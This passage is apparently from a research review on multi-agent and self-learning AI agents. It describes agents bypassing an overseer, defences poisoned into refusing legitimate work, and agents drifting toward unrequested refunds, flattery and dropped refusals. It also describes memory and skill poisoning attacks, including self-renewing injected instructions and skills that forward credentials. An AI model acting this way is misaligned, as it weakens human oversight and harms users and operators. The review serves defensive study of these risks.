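Hubs are also the best place to defend. In the example, making the ten hubs immune reduces R from 20 to about 0.2, whereas protecting ten agents at random would barely lower it. Orchestrators and message boards that every agent reads are obvious hubs.

The calculation assumes that a hub passes the message along each of its 400 connections as readily as an ordinary agent does along each of its 4. That is plausible for an orchestrator that sends the same instructions to all its workers, but less so for an agent that has to read and answer each message, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Real hubs may also have stricter checks than their workers, or weaker ones if they trust whatever workers report.

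### Safe members in an unsafe group

Non-composition differs from other failures because it can occur without any faulty or compromised member. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace it to four causes: agents know different things, networks amplify small disturbances, groups can act as agents themselves, and the shared state that members use to coordinate is also a target for attackers. They support this with a classification of threats, not a theorem.

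*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses three capabilities and one rule to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and the rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f, so the pair can reach f although neither agent can alone. In the earlier example, u₁ is access to customer records, u₂ is the ability to send email outside the company, and f is leaking the records. The failure requires a rule that combines capabilities. If every capability followed from a single other one, a group could reach only what some member could already reach alone.

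Spera, who works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the observation isn't new. Security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. Spera found such "and" rules in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks from public tests of tool use. These were ordinary tasks, in which booking a flight might need both a price and a visa check, so the figure shows that combinations are common but not how often they are dangerous.

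Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2024) paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, with a weaker model whose safeguards had been removed. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, but together they succeeded in 43%. The pair combined Claude 3 Opus's skill with the weaker model's compliance, and each model alone lacked one of the two.

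An operator can still check a group. In Spera's model, the operator lists all the capabilities in the group, then keeps adding any new ones the rules allow until there are none left to add. A computer can do this quickly even for long lists. But the operator has to know all the rules, and an agent that writes itself a new skill may add a rule after the check.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why it may be impossible to make a complete list when agents can run any code. Franco and Gershenson imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the worst cases remain intractable.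 They also conclude that agents that are each proven safe can be unsafe together.

These are worst-case results about a checker that must work for every agent. An operator can still prove that one particular agent is safe, which is easiest if the agent cannot run arbitrary code.

### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Safety also depends on whether people can stop an agent. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone can both bypass their overseer when they work side by side.

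The analysis starts from an earlier model of a single agent, which can act, ask a person first, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how valuable its action is, while the person knows the value but sometimes chooses wrongly. Asking is worthwhile if the agent is uncertain enough, because the person will probably block a harmful action. If the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to ask when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent asks whenever μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

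In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table lists agent 1's expected payoff first, then agent 2's.

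| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 does best by asking, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 does best by launching too, because asking would risk the manager running only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. Both agents expect to do better if they both ask, but neither will stick to asking.

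The example doesn't require a value as close to the limit of 0.5 as 0.48. Under the rule that Agrawal and colleagues derive, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign at between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount.

The result depends more heavily on how the payoffs combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents stay corrigible, however many there are, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agents with unrelated jobs may come close to this. Agents that share a budget or edit the same code usually won't, because the value of one agent's work depends on what the others do. Even a small departure from a simple sum can make corrigible agents stop being corrigible. If acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with μ = 0.4 stops asking when it expects the other to act. Agrawal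 and colleagues say that corrigibility usually fails across many ways of combining payoffs, but they leave the supporting plots to a later version.

The failure also depends on how reliable the agents expect the manager to be. With β = 1, the manager has about a 27% chance of approving a campaign that would lose 1. If the agents expected the manager never to make a mistake, asking would always be at least as good as launching, and the failure would disappear. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds, in a related model, that even a single agent can stop deferring when the person is fallible, when the game is repeated, or when getting human feedback lowers the payoff. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) derives what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible.

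Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and have fixed beliefs. Communication could help. An earlier version of their paper describes two national cyber-defence systems that each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a credible promise to wait might be enough to reach the better one. Learning could lead to either outcome, because an agent that remembers whether its partner waited or rushed ahead has a reason to do the same.

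It is unclear whether language-model agents weigh expected payoffs in this way. The mathematical model also assumes that each agent can launch without approval. If software outside the agents blocks every launch that a person hasn't approved, the agents can't both launch, whatever they prefer. This protection works only if no agent in the group can grant the approval itself.

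## Experiments that plant false lessons in an agent's memory and skills

The theorems about poisoned learners don't cover an agent that learns by saving text or code, so the evidence about such agents comes from experiments. Typically, researchers write an attack, let an agent encounter it during an ordinary task, and check whether the agent misbehaves in later tasks. Several teams have shown that it can, but their success rates are hard to compare because the teams measure success at different points in the agent's learning.

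### From an experience to an action

In this kind of learning, the agent records an experience, judges whether it is useful, stores a version of it, retrieves that version during a later task and acts on it. In the bank-account example, the assistant reads the stranger's email, decides that payment details are worth keeping, saves a note, finds the note when the next invoice arrives and pays the wrong account. The attacker needs all five steps to succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the agent would store the false note in about half of all attempts (0.8³ = 0.51) but pay the wrong account in only about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

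How much access an attacker needs depends on where the attack enters. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker puts false examples into the agent's memory, or into a knowledge base it consults, and finds a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve them. The attacker needs a way to write to the memory or knowledge base, and a later request has to contain the trigger.

MINJA (2025) attacks when the agent records its experience and needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sends requests to the agent, which saves the exchanges as its own experience. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) explains that the attacker words these requests so that the saved records resemble later requests, which makes the agent likely to retrieve them. The attack can harm other people only if their agent reads the memory where these records are saved.

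In Srivastava and He's attack, the attacker gives the agent a document, such as the introductory notes to a software project. The agent reads the document and runs code embedded in it, which fills a memory store with records of supposedly successful past work. Most agents of this type copy what worked before, so the attacker makes some of the records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as proven practice. Srivastava and He tested the attack on a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. Their main finding was that a few planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks.

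The experiment assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a stranger's document. An attacker who can get the agent to run code can often do damage before the agent learns anything. The result is therefore better evidence of how long a compromise can last than of how easily one begins.

### Text that survives in memory

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a web page. In the infection phase, the agent visits the page during a normal task and saves some of its text. In the trigger phase, the saved text makes the agent take an unauthorised action during an unrelated task. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

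Some agents keep only their most recent text and drop the oldest, so an ordinary injected instruction soon disappears. Yang and colleagues wrote an instruction that made the agent keep renewing it, and it stayed in memory for more than 20 later rounds. Other agents keep a large database and retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the current task. In a database of 3,000 entries, the attack left about 240 copies of its text, or roughly 8%. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were the attacker's. In the running estimate from the mathematical results, an attacker with 8% of the inputs has 8% of the influence. With retrieval, the attacker's influence can exceed their share of the entries, because they can word an entry so that it seems relevant to many different tasks.

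The researchers obtained these figures by giving the agents tasks that led them to the malicious page, 3 times for the agents with short memories and 300 times for those with databases. The experiment didn't measure how often an agent would come across such a page by itself.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. When the agent kept the raw text, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks. When it saved its own reflections or distilled lessons instead, the attack succeeded in 3% to 15%, apparently because the agent discarded the injected text as noise. Yang and colleagues reasonably don't accept this as a defence. An agent with an independent 12% chance of misbehaving in each task would have a 92% chance of misbehaving at least once in 20 tasks. But the same average could come from a few agents that adopted the instruction as a firm rule and many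 that ignored it, in which case an operator would need to find the few unsafe agents.

### Lessons that are true where they arise

An agent that distils lessons from experience can draw the wrong one from a correct example. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) exploit this weakness with an attack they call obsessive experience poisoning. It targets the step where the agent judges how valuable an experience is, and requires only user access. The attacker submits unusual cases where an unusual method really is correct, and describes a disaster that results from not using it. The agent then turns the method into a general rule.

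In one example, an agent that books travel reads about trips ruined by storms. It concludes that it must check the weather before every booking, and later checks the forecast for an indoor business meeting. This wastes time and money but does little other harm. A medical agent learned to favour the diagnosis with the most serious consequences, and then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, a similar but usually milder infection.

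Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required tools. An agent running on GPT-4o applied the false lesson in 59% of the maths problems, 52% of the medical questions and 72% of the tool requests. Its accuracy in maths fell from 93% to 39%. The same agent scored 91% with no memory, so learning had raised its accuracy by two percentage points, far less than the 54 it lost under attack.

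They conclude that more capable models may be more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is thin. Among the five models they compared directly, the small GPT-4o-mini was much less affected than the other four, which were affected to a similar degree. The newer GPT-5.4, tested in a different agent framework, lost more accuracy than GPT-4o in maths but less in medicine.

Calling the lessons "true" also needs qualifying. The table gives the share of tasks in which the GPT-4o agent applied the false lesson, by how much of each case the attacker supplied.

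| What the attacker supplied | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| The problem and a method that works for it | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| The problem, the method and an imagined disaster | 59% | 52% | 72% |

The true parts had little effect on their own, so the invented disasters caused most of the damage. The attack also did little when planted cases were a small part of the batch the agent reflected on, but its effect rose steeply as they came to fill the batch. Drawing lessons from many users' sessions together would therefore dilute the attack, while reflecting on each session separately would let the attacker fill a whole batch.

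Distilling lessons weakened the web-page attack but strengthened this one. The agent misapplied the planted cases in 59% of maths problems when it summarised them, compared with 47% when it kept them unsummarised. Neither form of memory is therefore safer against both attacks.

Wang and colleagues followed the agents for 50 further tasks, after which the attack still succeeded in 72% of tool requests. Most of these experiments follow agents for less time, but a busy assistant might complete 50 tasks in a week. Chen and colleagues note that a single success shows that an attack works, whereas showing that an agent has recovered requires checking everywhere the lesson might resurface, including after the agent starts learning again.

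### Skills that an agent writes for itself

An agent can store a misplaced lesson as code as well as text. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack called SkillPoison, which takes experiences that really succeeded and removes the conditions under which they did. The agent then writes a skill that does harm in other circumstances. A bad skill can be more dangerous than a bad note because the agent runs it.

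Lin and colleagues compared two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, running on GPT-5. Hermes reviews its recent work at regular intervals and writes new skills as executable files without approval. OpenClaw stores what it learns as data and holds any new capability in a queue until the user approves it. The researchers wrote 40 attack scenarios and ran each three times. Ten scenarios targeted the integrity of the agent's behaviour, ten the confidentiality of system data, ten the availability of the service and ten users' privacy.

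On Hermes's self-improvement pathway, all 40 scenarios left a lasting skill in every run. In one scenario, a retrieved document led Hermes to write a skill that worked normally but forwarded login credentials under certain conditions. In another, which involved no malicious input, a user confided in Hermes about stress at work and seeing a therapist, and Hermes wrote a skill that scanned for signs of the user's psychological state. These results measure what Hermes stored, so they are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures, which measure what an agent did.

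Hermes has a security scanner, but the self-improvement pathway doesn't use it. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that the scanner blocked 2.5% of attacks "on the evolution pathway". In their detailed results, however, this one block in 40 happened when a skill was installed from a public hub, which is a separate route. The scanner flagged three more attacks there in one run out of three but did not stop them. Scanning the skills that Hermes writes for itself would therefore probably stop few attacks.

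OpenClaw held all 40 attacks in its approval queue. But the experiment included no users to approve or reject them, so it didn't test how well the queue would work with a person in charge. A tired user might well approve a skill that looks like a handy utility. The queue also puts OpenClaw outside Lin and colleagues' own definition of a self-evolving agent, so in effect they compared an agent that changes itself with one that proposes changes.

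Their paper also makes a much broader claim, based on a different kind of evidence. They divide an agent system into five parts (the model, saved text, tools, the agent's own design and its links with other agents) and learning into five stages (initial setup, then proposing, evaluating, committing and using a change). Of the 25 combinations of part and stage, they rate 17 as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, 7 as high and 1 as partly mitigated.

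These ratings are the researchers' judgements about published attacks and system designs, not failure rates or results from the 40 attacks. Lin and colleagues rate every stage of an agent's changes to its own design as critical, yet in the experiment OpenClaw's queue held the attacks aimed at those stages. The paper also gives the number of combinations that Hermes exposes as four in one place and seven in another.

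### Filters and auditors

Wang and colleagues also tested several attacks against two fixed defences. One was a filter for openly malicious requests, and the other was an auditor, a language model that checks users' messages and saved memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against an agent solving school maths problems.

| Attack | No defence | Filter | Auditor |
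|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 98% | 3% | 4% |
| MINJA | 69% | 65% | 15% |
| OEP | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| MemoryGraft | 53% | 51% | 5% |
| AgentPoison | 46% | 49% | 6% |

The filter stopped only the direct injection, while the auditor sharply reduced every attack except OEP. Wang and colleagues designed OEP to pass such checks, but ran the other attacks in roughly their original form, on a task that some were not designed for. An attacker would rewrite a failed attack, so the low figures in the last column probably overstate how much an auditor protects an agent.

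Two other defences targeted the false generalisation itself. OEP's success in maths fell from 59% to 37% when the agent looked up a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, and to 29% when several agents debated the rule first. Both defences add work for each lesson, and neither restored the agent's original accuracy.

Wang and colleagues mention A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence for agent memory, as an example of anomaly detection that could catch openly malicious entries, but they did not test it against OEP. Each planted case looks plausible by itself, so an anomaly detector might miss it for the same reason the auditor did.

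### Defences that learn from attacks

An attacker can keep trying against a fixed defence until something works. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured this with two automated attacks that reword a harmful request until a model complies. The more successful attack worked against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash 98% of the time. Adding Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests, reduced the success rate only to 97.9%.

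Their alternative, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), learns from each attack that succeeds. After every task, a language model judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, SED turns the episode into a rule that sets out when it applies, what to check and how to respond. Before each new task, SED adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. With SED, the same rewording attack succeeded only 18% of the time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections from 49% to 0.42% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks.

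The result for rewording attacks is valuable because few experiments on learning agents let the attacker adapt to the defence. But these attackers were trying to get harmful requests past SED, not to influence what it learned. The AgentDojo figure may also be optimistic. Noor and Jiang report that the released evaluation code selects which episodes to learn from using the benchmark's answer key instead of the judge, but a deployed system would have no answer key.

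In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a learning defence from becoming too strict. Their system, Membrane, screens requests before they reach the agent. Each entry in its memory describes a type of attack and a similar but harmless request that Membrane should allow. To test Membrane on an unfamiliar attack, they withheld one type from its initial training, then sent it a stream of those attacks mixed with harmless requests.

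Membrane adapted, but it also refused more harmless requests. In a stream of persuasive requests to an agent, the share of attacks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. False refusals rose in 11 of the 12 streams, usually by less than in this one.

Choi and colleagues argue that the trade-off was worthwhile because their combined score for the two kinds of error improved. That score weighs the two error rates equally, and the test contained as many attacks as harmless requests. In real use, attacks are likely to be much rarer. If 1% of 10,000 requests were attacks, learning would make Membrane stop about 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more legitimate requests. This calculation is pessimistic because the harmless requests in the test were designed to resemble attacks, and most real ones don't. An operator would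 still need to know the actual mix of requests before deciding whether to let such a defence keep learning.

Choi and colleagues also poisoned Membrane's memory, using a different set of requests. When an attacker corrupted the feedback behind 20% of its lessons, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Attempts to make Membrane refuse harmless requests worked better, raising false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised them to 32.1%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought the rate back to 10.8%, but this defense requires Membrane to keep reliable records of where each entry came from.

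### Teaching a defence to refuse legitimate work

Noor and Jiang showed that an attacker can use SED's normal learning process to make it too strict. They tested an agent running on a Nemotron model in AgentDojo's simulation of Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent read a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel and followed it. SED's judge correctly recognised this as harmful, but SED often wrote too broad a rule, which treated adding people to channels as suspicious even when an authorised user asked for it.

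Without this episode, the agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate requests to add or invite people. After it, the agent completed 18 (36%). All ten runs were affected, but each run repeated the same five tasks. A second batch of runs gave a success rate of 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agent performed as well as before on unrelated tasks, and SED continued to block the original injection. An operator who monitored only successful attacks would therefore miss the drop in completed legitimate requests.

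The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction at least once, since otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, never obeyed it in 16 attempts each, but 16 attempts can't rule out a true rate of up to about 17%. One success was enough to teach SED the broad rule, and further successes made no difference. Agents that readily obey hidden instructions most need a defence like SED, but they also make it easiest for an attacker to poison that defence.

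More direct attacks on SED failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get the attacker's own text into a rule, to bury a useful rule under many others, and to make SED merge its rules into an unsafe one. They also gave the judge forged evidence in ten cases and split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps in three. The judge decided correctly every time, apparently because it assessed the agent's actions rather than the claims in the text. The tests were small, and the researchers devised the attacks themselves, so a determined attacker might still succeed.

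The broad rule stayed in SED's memory as the agent went on to do harmless work. The rule's effect weakened, and success on legitimate requests recovered to 60–65%, but the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to stop SED from adopting such a broad rule. Showing it a similar harmless request along with the attack, an idea they took from Membrane, raised success from 52% to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated harmless requests, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised success to 88%. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, showing the harmless request worked better than testing the rule. Neither method fully restored the agent's performance. In some of the remaining failures, the agent refused requests from authorised users even though the rule correctly exempted them.

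## Experiments on agents that drift or are steered through feedback

An agent can learn to do harm even if nobody plants anything in its memory. It may pick up a bad habit from its own successes, or the people who rate its work may steer it toward harmful behavior, by accident or on purpose.

### How rewarding success selects for shortcuts

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that takes an agent in a direction its developers didn't intend. It introduces the term with the example of a customer-service agent that learns from its ratings that refunds make customers happy, and starts offering them to people who never asked. This happens without anyone lying to the agent, because the ratings measure how pleased customers are but not what the refunds cost the company.

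A modest advantage in ratings is enough to make a rare response common if the agent keeps copying what worked. Suppose a refund earns a top rating 90% of the time and a patient explanation of the rules earns one 60% of the time. In each new round, the agent uses each response in proportion to the top ratings it earned in the previous round, so the odds of a refund grow by half (90/60 = 1.5). An agent that starts by refunding 1% of complaints will refund 57% of them after 12 rounds. Subtracting the cost of refunds from the reward would fix this case, but the developer has to anticipate each such cost.

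Selection can also favour harm without any ratings from users. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the best way to organise calls to a model, to improve an agent's coding over 20 rounds. The agent's refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement, which generated three answers and chose the best, looked harmless. But the selection step favoured detailed answers, and a working attack is more detailed than a refusal. If each answer is independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three are refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), so the observed fall is about what one would expect if the selection step never picked a refusal when it had an alternative.

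### Drift in what an agent remembers

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that distils its past work into written strategies. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times. They then gave it requests for malicious code. The model refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies but only 54.4% with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

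This is a large effect from harmless work, but its cause is unclear. The model was compared only with the same model without any memory, so the strategies themselves might have weakened its caution, or any long passage about completing coding tasks might have done the same. Giving the model an equally long text on another subject would help separate these explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new case where the shortcut was wrong. In one test, an agent that had often succeeded by reassuring worried patients told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025 followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure measures how readily a model copies a bad pattern, not how often an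 agent would develop one by itself.

They also let a service agent build up a history over 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The experiment used only one scenario and ten test requests, so it is closer to a case study than a measurement, but it does show that a single experience can be enough to make an agent much less safe.

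Saved tools can cause similar problems. One agent wrote a tool to strip personal details from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task of each pair 65.5% of the time on average. But some of the tools were insecure from the start, and there was no comparison with agents that write a new tool each time, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from reuse.

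An agent might also pass on a harmful goal deliberately. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by instructing agents to be misaligned in one session. In 164 of 200 combinations of scenario and model, an agent with ordinary instructions later acted on a goal saved in that session in at least one of eight runs. This never happened when the first agent also had ordinary instructions, so the experiment shows that memory can carry a harmful goal, but not that agents tend to form one.

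### Experience that overrides a trained habit

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong et al., 2025) tested whether rewards received after training could undo a habit learned in training. Agents solved maths problems either by running code, which deducted 0.7 points from their score, or by reasoning without it, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Running code therefore loses half a point on an easy problem that the agent would have solved anyway. On a hard problem, it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points (0.5/5).

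Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, to run code when appropriate. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and the other from numerical rewards (GRPO). The agents then worked through easy problems, with a record of their choices and rewards in the prompt, before facing hard ones. The table shows their results on hard problems before any easy ones and after five rounds.

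| Model | Ran code, before | Ran code, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The GRPO version's use of code fell by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for the model with no extra training, so about half of the fall happens even without a trained habit to override. Han and colleagues conclude that strong training can make the collapse worse, because both trained versions ended up less accurate than the untrained one. This is weak evidence, since the final gaps are small and the DPO version's accuracy moved between 43% and 53% over the five rounds.

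Skipping a tool isn't dangerous in itself. The weights never changed, so an operator could restore the original behaviour by clearing the record from the prompt.

### Drift in the weights

Shao and colleagues compared open models before and after they trained themselves. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether the code gives the right result. Every model that trained on material it had generated became less safe, even when that material contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers ran 200 steps of this training on two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually instead of collapsing as it had in the refund experiment.

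SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, lost its caution more completely. It initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after practising on tasks of increasing difficulty, it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

These experiments compare the trained model only with the same model before training. Earlier research found that ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the drift may have little to do with the model choosing what it trains on. Operators face the same practical problem either way, but the decline has more time to build up in an agent that keeps training.

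*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) provides a better control. Small models with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store by day. Each night, Kongsilp trained an add-on to their weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The only planned differences between groups were the judge and that the models trained on true outcomes didn't get retries. The table gives average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks after 14 days.

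| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's comments | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly for about a week and then got worse. Five models that also read the user's comments continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5, while one trained on true outcomes scored 61. Nightly weight updates were therefore not harmful in themselves. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

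Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. In one version, three of five shopping models collapsed after the first night because they had learned from one to three failed attempts. In each case, the simulated user had thanked the model warmly for trying and left. A malicious user could presumably thank a model for failed attempts on purpose, though these experiments included no attacker. A stricter version ignored most polite thanks, and four of its five models did well for two weeks. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, apparently because they had too few lessons, although the lessons remained clean.

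Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help if the users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test where the customer saw only the conversation, 80% of the lessons the models learned came from failures for which the customer had thanked them. These models lost the ability to complete tasks rather than their safety training, but the same problem would affect safety, because a user who can't see that an agent has skipped a security check may well give it a good rating.

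### Ratings that change a model for everyone

The best-known story of users corrupting a learning system is that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Some of its worst posts, however, came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and gave no technical account of how Tay learned. The incident shows that hostile users will turn up quickly, but it is poor evidence that they can poison a model's weights.

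*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access and can ask questions and rate the answers, but cannot write training examples. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of hostile and ordinary ratings. They then tested it with open questions and with questions that offered a true and a false answer.

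| What the attacker promoted | Hostile ratings | Type of question | Answers that matched the attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | Two choices | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 (1%) | Two choices | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | Open | 60% |
| False claims | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | Open | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time for the invented animal and 34% of the time for the financial news. Hostile ratings more than doubled the financial news figure when they made up just 1% of the total. Getting the model to state a false claim in response to an open question was much harder. Its answers about the animal and the news mostly matched its earlier training, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. Insecure code was an exception, perhaps because the model could already write it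 and the attack only had to make it do so more often.

In the theorems about running averages, the damage depends on the attacker's share of the inputs, but Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. They suggest that honest ratings about other subjects do little to counteract hostile ones, so a few hundred hostile ratings can outweigh the honest ones on a subject that few honest users ask about. The attack would probably need more ratings on a popular subject, where many people would mark the false answer down.

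The size of the effect also depends on the training method. The results in the table come from KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, the attack produced the false answer in about 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones. This looks much weaker, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They built the datasets themselves instead of attacking a running service, and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

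Some training methods may be able to limit such attacks. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, for one method, the number of hostile preferences an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of users. If the number of users rose from 10,000 to a million, the attacker would need ten times as many hostile preferences, but the share of users required would fall to a tenth of what it was.

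Ordinary user ratings have already made a frontier model worse without any attacker involved. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Many people like being agreed with, and OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

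### Flooding the web to reach later models

An attacker who can't manipulate a model's feedback might try to influence its next round of training. In January 2026, *Science* published a policy forum by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. It warns that swarms of AI personas could fill the web with fabricated material, which developers would then collect as training data. Language models can already produce such material cheaply, but the warning also depends on three forecasts: that swarms will produce it on a large scale, that enough of it will get past developers' filters, and that it will change what later models say.

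Some experimental evidence supports the last step. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker's success depends much more on the number of planted samples than on their share of the training data. If that holds for web pages, the growth of the web will dilute an attack less than one might hope. But a large set of planted pages meant to change what a model says about a war or an election has to compete with much genuine writing on the same subject. Hillel and colleagues' results on open questions suggest that replacing what a model has already learned takes far more material than adding a preference where it has none.

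This attack would be slow, since months can pass between collecting the data and releasing a model. It also affects static agents, because an agent with fixed weights can still run on a model that learned from polluted pages. If the pollution was there from the beginning, the operator has no earlier clean version to restore.

### Reviewing, testing and reversing updates

Shao and colleagues recommend that operators record every change an agent makes to itself, test each change for safety before it takes effect, and keep a safe version to return to. They describe these measures as necessary but not sufficient.

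Human review works best for text, but the reviewer has to judge how the agent will use a lesson as well as whether it is true. "Customers give high ratings after refunds" is accurate, and a reviewer might approve it without foreseeing that the agent would issue many unrequested refunds. For an update to the weights, the reviewer can read the training examples but not the resulting change. Kongsilp's failed purchases, each followed by warm thanks, would be easy to miss among thousands of real successes.

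Testing how an updated model behaves takes time. A tester needs about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of requests. If each request is a ten-minute agent task, testing for one kind of failure takes 50 hours of running time. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would have to run at least ten of these tasks at a time to finish before the next update. An agent that saves a new memory after every task changes far too often to be tested this way.

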